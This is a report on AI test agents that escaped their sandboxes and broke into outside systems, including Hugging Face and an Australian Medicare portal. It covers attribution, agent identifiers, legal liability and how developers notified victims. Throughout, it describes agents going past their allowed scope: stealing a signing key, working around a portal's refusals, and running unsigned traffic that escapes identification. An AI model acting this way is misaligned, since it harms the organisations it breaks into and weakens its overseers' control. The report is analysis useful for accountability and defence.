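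Cable and colleagues are fairly sure about agent activity from 6 March 2026, and the later traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. They are less sure that cruder requests from November 2025 came from the same agents. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. That acknowledgement probably covers the Australian case, so their inference about it seems to have been right. Outsiders can still miss a great deal. Account holders can make their urlquery requests private, and agents had tried to register an account in June, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026).

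A week later, the same team reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to the US Department of Education's civil rights data site on 17 June, including one crude, unsuccessful break-in attempt. The requests were for data on one measure of race-based bullying in four states for one school year. Those details match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google that tests how well agents find information online.

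This identifies the task very well, but anyone can download the benchmark. More than 10,000 of the requests, or roughly one in twenty, carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests OpenAI, and nearly all of these were aimed at the same question. A researcher testing OpenAI's models could also have chosen that label. Two news reports describe OpenAI's response differently, although both draw on The New York Times. Common Dreams says the company confirmed that its AI had meddled with the Education Department's site. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* says the company confirmed incidents at the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission and was still investigating the one at Education. The second version is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

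Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada concerning divorce records from 1905 to 1911, of which 13 carried attempted attacks. The tactics resembled those of agents they had attributed to OpenAI, and the dates were close, but they considered this too little evidence for a confident attribution and did not name anyone as responsible. That seems right, because models from several developers are known to behave in similar ways.

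TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reports that one researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, judged the agents behind the scans "highly likely" to be OpenAI's, partly because of labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" and a connection to another wiki that OpenAI's agents had used. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing, but this does not confirm his attribution.

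By October, Transluce was listing cases in which investigators could describe the task in detail but could not identify the model or its operator. In one of these cases, agents had analysed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a benchmark question, splitting their code across 42 web addresses.

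## Would identifiers for AI agents make intruders traceable?

If every agent carried an identifier that outsiders could check, investigators would not have to infer an agent's model and operator from its behaviour. Several groups have proposed such identifiers, mostly to help websites deal with search crawlers and shopping assistants. Their usefulness to the victim of an intrusion would depend on who attaches them and whether the agent can leave them off.

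### Ways to name an agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. It compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the history of that aircraft. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started it or that it started. If an agent began flooding web forums with junk, each forum could report the ID to the company running the agent. The company would see that all the complaints concerned one session and could shut it down. If a forum only cancelled the agent's access key, the agent could move on to the next forum.

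*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a later paper with Chan as corresponding author, is also a proposal. It includes identifiers in a wider set of shared systems outside the agents. These systems would attribute actions, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

The proposal closest to general use is Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the main draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, and Major works at Google. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the working group had planned to submit finished specifications in April 2026. It appears to have adopted Meunier and Major's draft only in August.

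Companies are already using the protocol. Google signs some of its agents' requests, and Cloudflare automatically checks the signatures on traffic from ChatGPT's cloud browser, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. By November 2026, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had more than 800 entries, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

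A simpler method is for an AI developer to publish the network addresses its products use. OpenAI does this, but warns that a match identifies a network it operates, not a particular user. The lists can also be out of date. A developer listed missing address ranges in a forum thread about *unpublished IP addresses*, and OpenAI added them to its list on 8 July 2026.

Visitors to a website also send the name of their software, but nobody verifies it. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) cites Amazon's complaint that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, identifies itself as ordinary Chrome.

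### One signed request, step by step

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, runs a shopping assistant that visits the spare-parts shop's website. Under Meunier and Major's draft, a signed visit would work like this:

1. Larkfield creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its own machines, where the software that sends the assistant's requests can use it, and publishes the public key on its website.
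2. Before sending a request, the software signs the shop's domain name, the times at which the signature begins and expires, a label for the key, and the web address of Larkfield's key list.
3. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the key list or uses a recent copy. It checks that the signature matches a key on the list and has not expired.
4. If the check succeeds, the shop records Larkfield's web address beside the request. It can then limit or block Larkfield's signed requests even if they arrive from a different network address.

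The signature proves that the sender held a key that Larkfield publishes. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

A valid Larkfield signature may not prove that Larkfield sent the request. The draft lets a sender sign the shop's name without signing the page requested or the data submitted. Anyone who copies such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry limit of 24 hours. A shop can prevent reuse by requiring a number that works only once, but it then has to keep a record of the numbers already used. If the shop finds an attack command with a valid Larkfield signature, it should check what the signature covered before blaming Larkfield.

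The shop also needs somebody to contact. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a small public file in which an agent's provider can list contact addresses, the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. Nearly every field is optional, including the contact addresses. The file describes the service as a whole, so the shop would have to send Larkfield the time and details of the request, and Larkfield would have to find the session in its own logs.

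Cloudflare illustrates the remaining gap with Ezra, an imaginary assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. In November Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed a framework that would give websites graduated levels of information about the person behind an agent. They were still forming a working group for it.

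### Three agents put to the test

The table compares the identifiers on a cooperative agent, a developer's agent that has left its permitted network path, and an open-weight agent run by a criminal.

| Identifier | Cooperative agent | Developer's stray agent | Criminal's open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | Leads to the session | Missing if the agent switches to a tool that doesn't send it | Missing, made up or borrowed |
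| Signed request | Leads to the provider | Missing, unless the operator's network adds the signature | Missing, or valid for a throwaway domain |
| Published addresses | Lead to the provider's network | Help only with direct traffic from a listed address | Lead at best to somebody else's network |

A victim of the cooperative agent could use any of these identifiers to find out whom to contact. The instance ID is the most useful because the company running the agent can use it to find the exact session. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the company might still not respond.

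A stray agent may send unsigned requests even if it isn't trying to hide. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents reached the open internet through the package store. OpenAI had not meant them to get there, so it had little reason to give them a browser that signed its requests. Even if a harness signs everything its browser tool sends, an agent can write its own program to send a request, and that request will carry no signature.

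An operator can prevent this by adding the identifier at a gateway that all outgoing traffic must pass through, whichever tool the agent uses. The gateway has to decrypt encrypted web requests to sign them, which takes extra work and exposes their contents to the operator. It also can't sign traffic that takes another route. If OpenAI had run such a gateway in July, it could have signed the agents' requests to the hijacked Modal container, but the container's own requests to Hugging Face would have left Modal's network unsigned.

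A signature on the first of those connections could still have helped. If the logs that Hugging Face recovered from the container had included signed requests from OpenAI's gateway, Hugging Face might have learned whom to call before its disclosure of 16 July. For that to happen, the container would have had to record the signatures, and the agents would have had to connect to it directly rather than through another service.

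The gateway's private key would also need better protection than the package store's signing key, which the agents stole. With the gateway's key, they could have signed whatever they liked from anywhere.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is previewing a related measure for use inside an operator's own systems. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, AWS gives each agent an identity based on information from the service running it, and customers can use its logs to attribute actions to individual agents. Before July, many of OpenAI's test runs shared one credential for the package store, a problem that separate identities would address. But because the identity comes from the service running the agent, commands relayed through a hijacked machine elsewhere would not automatically carry it.

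Web Bot Auth also leaves out much of the traffic in an intrusion. The working group's charter covers websites that mainly serve people and excludes programming interfaces and non-web protocols. An intruder with stolen cloud credentials often uses those interfaces.

A criminal can leave an agent's requests unsigned. They can also easily register a domain, publish a key there, send correctly signed requests for a week and then abandon the domain. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest senders who want websites to recognise them. The domain may leave registration and payment records, but a rented server may leave such records too.

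Chan and colleagues suggest that governments or websites could require IDs for consequential actions, such as large payments. This would make some abuse harder, but an intruder who enters through a software flaw is already bypassing the owner's rules. In their example, police trace a set of scam calls to the agent that started them all. Chan and colleagues cautiously estimate that IDs would save the police time, but would not necessarily let them do anything they couldn't do by tracing network addresses.

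*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers an alternative to registering every agent in advance. The agent takes in a canary, a distinctive piece of content, and the model's vendor can then search its records for that content. One version is designed to work even if an adversary tries to reword or filter the canary. This might work on a developer's stray agent if the developer keeps the text the agent takes in and searches it, but not on an open-weight model that a criminal runs privately.

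### What a missing identifier means

Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a site learns nothing about a sender from a missing one. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some requests even from participating agents, so a site that blocked every unsigned request would block some of Google's legitimate traffic. According to the article, Google advises websites to keep relying mainly on its older checks.

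A missing signature becomes informative only when almost every honest agent signs. Suppose a site receives 10,000 automated requests a day, and 100 of them come from intruders who never sign:

| Honest requests with a signature | Unsigned requests | Share of unsigned requests from intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,010 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 1,090 | 9% |
| 99% | 199 | 50% |

If legitimate agents sign 10% of their requests, investigating unsigned requests is hardly better than picking requests at random, since 1% of all the requests are hostile. If they sign 99%, an unsigned request is worth investigating. The site also has to tell unsigned bots from human visitors, whose browsers don't sign requests either. The IETF group's charter excludes work on this problem.

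An operator can get much closer to 100% on its own network. If the gateway signs everything that is supposed to leave, an unsigned connection at the network's edge means something has left by another route. That could warn a developer about a stray agent before any victim notices it. A victim elsewhere on the internet cannot draw the same conclusion from an unsigned connection.

### Costs, and the proponents' replies

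Instance IDs create a privacy risk because websites can record them and share records of an agent's activity. The company running the agent may also keep a table linking each ID to a user account. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal this table, or a government could demand it. Investigators need the same table to link an ID to a person, so deleting it would protect users but make tracing harder. As a compromise, Chan and colleagues suggest selective disclosure, in which a website might see that an agent has passed a safety check while only the authorities could learn who its user is.

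Web Bot Auth avoids some of this by forbidding keys tied to a specific person. Many participants still objected when the working group met in November 2025. According to the IETF minutes, Eric Rescorla defended anonymous browsing, and Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer group's bot that checks which prices an anonymous visitor sees. A shop that could identify the bot could block it. Gillmor also feared that the protocol would create a fast lane for well-resourced companies, and Alissa Cooper worried about well-intentioned independent operators with little money.

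Meunier replied that the work was also meant to win bots fair access to the web. The draft he wrote with Major requires no prior agreement between a bot and a website, so anyone who can publish a key on a secure website can take part. They also state that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials in which agents without IDs keep their access. For people who run their own agents, they suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

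These replies address the cost of getting an identifier more than how websites use it. A small operator may be able to publish a key cheaply but still be turned away by a large shop that admits only agents from operators it already knows.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that sites limit automated traffic without linking each request to a particular sender. The working group put both approaches on the agenda for its July 2026 meeting. The anonymous approach is better for privacy but would do little to help the victim of an intrusion find the agent's operator.

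Identifiers can also point to the wrong party. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. Larkfield could remove the key from its published list, but websites may keep using saved copies of the list until those expire. The draft's sample list allows a copy to last 24 hours, so a thief could keep signing as Larkfield for up to a day after Larkfield noticed the theft.

The same harm can occur without any theft if a website recognises keys by their labels and does not check who published them. An attacker could then sign with their own key and name Larkfield as the sender. The website would blame Larkfield, which could not detect or stop the impersonation. Meunier and Major forbid relying on labels alone, but they cannot make every website follow the rule.

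Chan and colleagues worry especially about innocent users who lack the money or expertise to show that an ID system has failed. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive or rely on it alone.

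## Who is answerable when no human ordered the intrusion?

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 settled whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not whether anybody had committed a crime or owed Hugging Face money. OpenAI caused the intrusion in the sense that it would not have happened without the company's test, but nothing made public suggests that anyone there intended it. Whether a court could punish OpenAI or make it pay depends on which law applies, because most hacking offences require intention and a claim for carelessness does not.

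An operator can intend a break-in without choosing the victim, as when a criminal tells an agent to attack everything in a range of addresses. The case is harder when the operator, like OpenAI, authorised attacks only on test targets.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access without authorisation. According to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), prosecutors must also be ready to show that the accused knew at the time why the access was not allowed. OpenAI's staff set agents to attack programs supplied for that purpose, so they seem to have intended only authorised access.

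The agents had identified the attack as out of scope, but a court cannot put a model on trial. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. That is a good argument for changing the law, but a prosecutor today would have no employee who knowingly carried out the attack. US law can hold a company criminally liable for what an employee knowingly does at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. It is doubtful that this rule extends to software.

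Leonard Bailey, a former prosecutor who led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the Act as it stands. But Michael Zweiback, another former prosecutor, who led a similar unit in Los Angeles, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) that the department does have laws to use against a company that tests agents recklessly. The Act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so Bailey's view seems the safer reading.

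A prosecutor might try to prove wilful blindness instead. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described a wilfully blind person as one who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were getting into the company's own network, and they let the test continue. They were wilfully blind only if they also thought the agents were highly likely to enter somebody else's computers and deliberately avoided finding out. The published record suggests they more likely misjudged an alert, though internal messages might show otherwise.

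Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that after several such intrusions a developer can no longer claim not to have known. But a developer can be almost sure that somebody will suffer a break-in without knowing who or when. If one test run in 1,000 leads to an intrusion, for example, the chance of at least one intrusion in 5,000 runs is about 99.3% (1 − 0.999^5000). Similarly, a company that builds enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will die, but prosecutors do not usually call that knowingly killing someone. A developer's knowledge of earlier intrusions is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness than of knowingly causing a break-in.

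Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the intended access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the criminal with the range of addresses would be guilty. OpenAI's staff would probably not be guilty. Section 3 covers recklessly impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

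The operator's legal position changes once it learns that its agent is inside someone else's system. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger by accident and then done nothing about it. A British prosecutor could argue the same against an operator that hears from a victim and leaves its agent running, though this is untested for computer offences.

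### The Morris worm

Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the July incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on 2 November 1988. It infected 10% of the machines on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident*.

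Morris wanted the worm to spread unnoticed, so he made it check whether each machine already had a copy. He feared that administrators would program their machines to falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and machines across the country slowed down or crashed.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, and upheld his conviction. He had been sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

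Morris and OpenAI are comparable in that both ran experiments that caused other people damage they had not wanted. Under *Morris*, not wanting the damage is no defence for someone who meant to gain access. But the two cases differ on access, because Morris wrote the worm to enter strangers' machines and released it onto the internet himself, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

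Congress has since rewritten the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that Morris broke, but the offences closest to his still require intentional access. *Morris* would therefore be a much better precedent against a developer that deliberately let an agent into other people's systems and underestimated the harm than against one that never intended the access.

### Claims for compensation

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused its loss. American judges sometimes follow *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) and compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If pausing a test costs $100,000 and continuing it carries a 2% chance of an intrusion that does $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $200,000 and the company should pause. If the chance is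 0.5%, the expected harm is $50,000 and continuing looks reasonable. A court would therefore ask what risk OpenAI should have seen in June.

OpenAI could point out that the agents escaped through flaws unknown to the software's maker. A claimant could reply that OpenAI had removed the models' filters, had seen agents misuse the store, and had restarted the tests within three days of the store's failure. The claimant seems to have a fairly strong case that OpenAI did not take enough care.

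A negligence claim is weaker on the kind of loss, because many American courts do not let victims recover purely financial losses from a defendant with whom they had no prior relationship, and Hugging Face's known costs were mostly staff time and rebuilding. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, but it excludes claims for negligent software design and again raises the question of whether anyone intended the intrusion.

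In the Los Angeles Times, Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. Under the traditional rule, a tiger's keeper is usually liable for harm it causes even if the cage was locked. A victim could argue that testing unfiltered hacking models is similarly dangerous, and if a court agreed, the victim would not have to prove carelessness. But courts have mostly reserved this kind of liability for activities such as blasting, where the harm is physical.

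Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed or used an AI cannot argue that it "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. This addresses a worry reported in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers*, that talk of AI making its own choices lets companies avoid responsibility. But defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault, and prosecutors must still prove the intention that a hacking offence requires.

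Under contract law, a party that breaks a promise is usually liable whatever its intentions. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the two presumably had agreed terms, but whether those covered agents using stolen accounts would depend on the wording. Many victims will have no contract with the developer.

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was careful. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims both product liability and negligence, but the case is not about an intrusion. Product liability fits the July incident badly because OpenAI had never sold the persistent model, and the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the filters that customers get. It would fit better if a business bought an agent and used it as instructed, and the agent then broke into a supplier's network.

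### Dividing the fault

| Party | What a court might blame it for | What it could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Removing filters and continuing after warnings | The agents used flaws nobody knew about |
| Testing contractor | Leaving a supposedly sealed test connected to the internet | The developer approved the setup |
| Hosting customer | Letting anyone run code without a login | The agents would have found another machine |
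| Victim | Exposed credentials, or ignored alerts | Poor security gives nobody permission to enter |

OpenAI ran the July test itself, but developers also buy hacking tests from contractors such as Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A contractor that runs the agents is the operator, so the questions about intention apply first to its staff. Mistakes are easy to make because the developer may assume the contractor has isolated the test, while the contractor assumes the developer has cut off the model's internet access. Their contract can settle which of them bears the cost, but it does not bind the victim.

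The victim's share of the blame depends on whose credentials were exposed. The 14 credentials that an agent found in a public dataset belonged to Hugging Face's users, so the company may not have been at fault for the leak. It had more control over the single credential that gave access to two clusters, and over the alert that never reached an engineer. The victim's fault would not excuse a criminal intruder, but it can reduce the victim's compensation.

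In a hypothetical case, a victim loses $2 million and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer, 15% to the contractor, 5% to the hosting customer and 10% to the victim. The victim can recover $1.8 million. Because the loss is financial, California law lets the victim collect the full $1.8 million from the developer, which can then claim $300,000 from the contractor and $100,000 from the hosting customer. If the contractor's agreement limits its liability to the developer to $100,000, the developer ends up paying $1.6 million instead of $1.4 million.

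### Lawsuits and official inquiries

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face later indicated it would not take legal action. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, then sued OpenAI on 29 September, apparently the first case over the intrusion (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026).

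Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness, and seeks an order against further unauthorised access. LASST was not hacked itself, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and argues that responding to the incident diverted its resources. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case may survive a challenge to LASST's right to sue. Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly will probably be harder. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

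California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He does not have to show that the state itself suffered a break-in, because he alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (harm to the community at large). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's own timeline, its staff found Hugging Face's credentials on 20 July and contacted the company themselves. The discrepancy matters because the case concerns what OpenAI knew and when.

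OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but it could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Orders to change its testing or give up profits could cost OpenAI far more.

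Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that its subpoenas produced mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. The second point may not help OpenAI much, because a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee. No court had ruled on the state's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

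Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, and Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A separate suit by eight states concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not intrusions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. At the beginning of October it had not said whether it had found any violation. In mid-October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that people should answer for what they tell a tool to do, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. That principle applies more easily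 to a criminal who directs an agent than to the July incident, in which the tool did something nobody had told it to do.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions on 9 September, with answers due by 1 October. He called it "reckless" to continue testing when OpenAI knew agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the METR and Redwood investigation he cited did not determine when OpenAI became aware. The June alert in OpenAI's own report better supports his claim, though it does not show that anyone knew about Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already answered a House request for incident logs a week late and only in part.

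A criminal case looks less likely. The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September, and its director, Kash Patel, told Hawley that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, has said the Justice Department will investigate anyone in AI who breaks criminal law, but that leaves open whether OpenAI did.

### If the model had been Chinese

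Schneier also asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the attack, and predicted "an international crisis". He may be right about the politics, but attributing an intrusion to a state under international law requires much more than showing that the model came from one of its companies.

The *Articles on State Responsibility*, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, are the usual statement of the rules on when a state is responsible for an act. A state answers for its own organs, such as its army or intelligence service. It answers for a private company if the company acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but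 did not attribute their abuses to it because there was no proof that it had effective control of the operations. By that standard, an accident at a Chinese laboratory would not be China's act, even if the government had funded the laboratory.

A state can still be at fault if it knowingly lets others use its territory to harm another country, though governments disagree about how far this duty applies online.

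The rules are stricter when a state runs the agent. A state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their instructions, and the general rules of state responsibility do not require intent. If a military's test agent escaped and broke into a foreign company, "nobody ordered it" would be a weaker defence for that state than for OpenAI in a criminal court.

The agent that attacked the European telecoms provider used DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model. The model's origin does not identify the attacker, since an agent that uses a Chinese model may not have a Chinese operator.

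For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, the public did not know whose agents had attacked the company. A government that blamed China and retaliated in that time would have punished the wrong country. Under the Articles, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible, and a state that misjudges who is responsible does so at its own risk, according to the Commission's commentary. Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally ask the other state to stop and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. A state may use military force only in response to an armed attack, and the theft of code and passwords falls far short of that.

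Asking first carries a risk, because a state that attacked deliberately can call it an accident and use the time to destroy evidence. The victim's government can test that claim by requesting the agent's instructions and logs and by checking whether the intrusions stop. The accused state could forge the records, but they would have to match the victim's own. Meanwhile, the victim can keep shutting the intruder out.

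## When and how have AI developers told the organisations their agents reached?

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and needed OpenAI only to learn whose agents were responsible. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, learned of an intrusion from an email that OpenAI sent almost twelve weeks after it happened. An organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion cannot respond until somebody there reads the developer's message.

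The table gives the dates for the known cases, all in 2026. Those for the Australian cases are in Australian time.

| Organisation reached (developer) | Access | Developer learned of it | Developer told the organisation | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Modal customer (OpenAI) | 9 July | Unknown | Unknown | By 28 July |
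| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three other Australian bodies (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | Between 10 and 24 September | 24 September |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | May and June | Probably 21 June | Unknown | Early September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Between 16 and 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Those affected by a fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August | Unknown | By early September |
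| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 October |
| Unnamed, if any (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 September |

The Hugging Face dates are the best established. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the link was discovered on 20 July and announced publicly on 21 July, by which time OpenAI had notified Hugging Face. The Modal customer's case was public by 28 July, the date of the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database.

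The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July and that the tests behind them went back to April. Anthropic began its search only after the Hugging Face intrusion became public on 16 July, so it must have found the cases between those dates. ITPro reports that Anthropic has notified those affected by the fourth case, but does not give the date.

There is little evidence on Google. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life dates the intrusions by Google's Gemini model to May and calls them the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, although Anthropic's case from January is earlier. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, adds only that Gemini got in by guessing login details. There is even less evidence on Meta. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment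 incidents* lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months afterwards, but does not say whether Meta's or Moonshot's agents had reached anybody else's systems.

How soon a developer tells an organisation about an intrusion depends largely on how well it watches its agents, and then on what it does once it learns of the intrusion. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, then told the company within about a day. After learning of the Medicare portal intrusion, it took at least 29 days to give notice. The Hugging Face case was an emergency because the company had already announced an intrusion and its stolen credentials might still have worked. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reading old records, and nothing forced it to act quickly.

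### The Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website where researchers look up aggregated figures, such as how much Australia spends on a medicine. In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards on public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turned to the Medicare website between four and five in the morning on 19 June.

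The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read some of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

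The notice of 10 September came 83 days after the access, with both dated in the same time zone. Counting from 18 June, the Australian government's date for the access, gives 84 days, but that was the date in the United States, and it was already 19 June in Australia.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. At 2.42 on the morning of Thursday 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. A daily sweep of the inbox found the message at 2.12 on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, when the agency also reported the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did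 not hear until nine days after the email.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the intrusion from New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the intrusion, then told nobody in Australia for at least 29 days. The remaining 14 days followed the email. Officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to, according to documents the government later tabled in parliament.

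According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Albanese said he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had given notice was "unacceptable".

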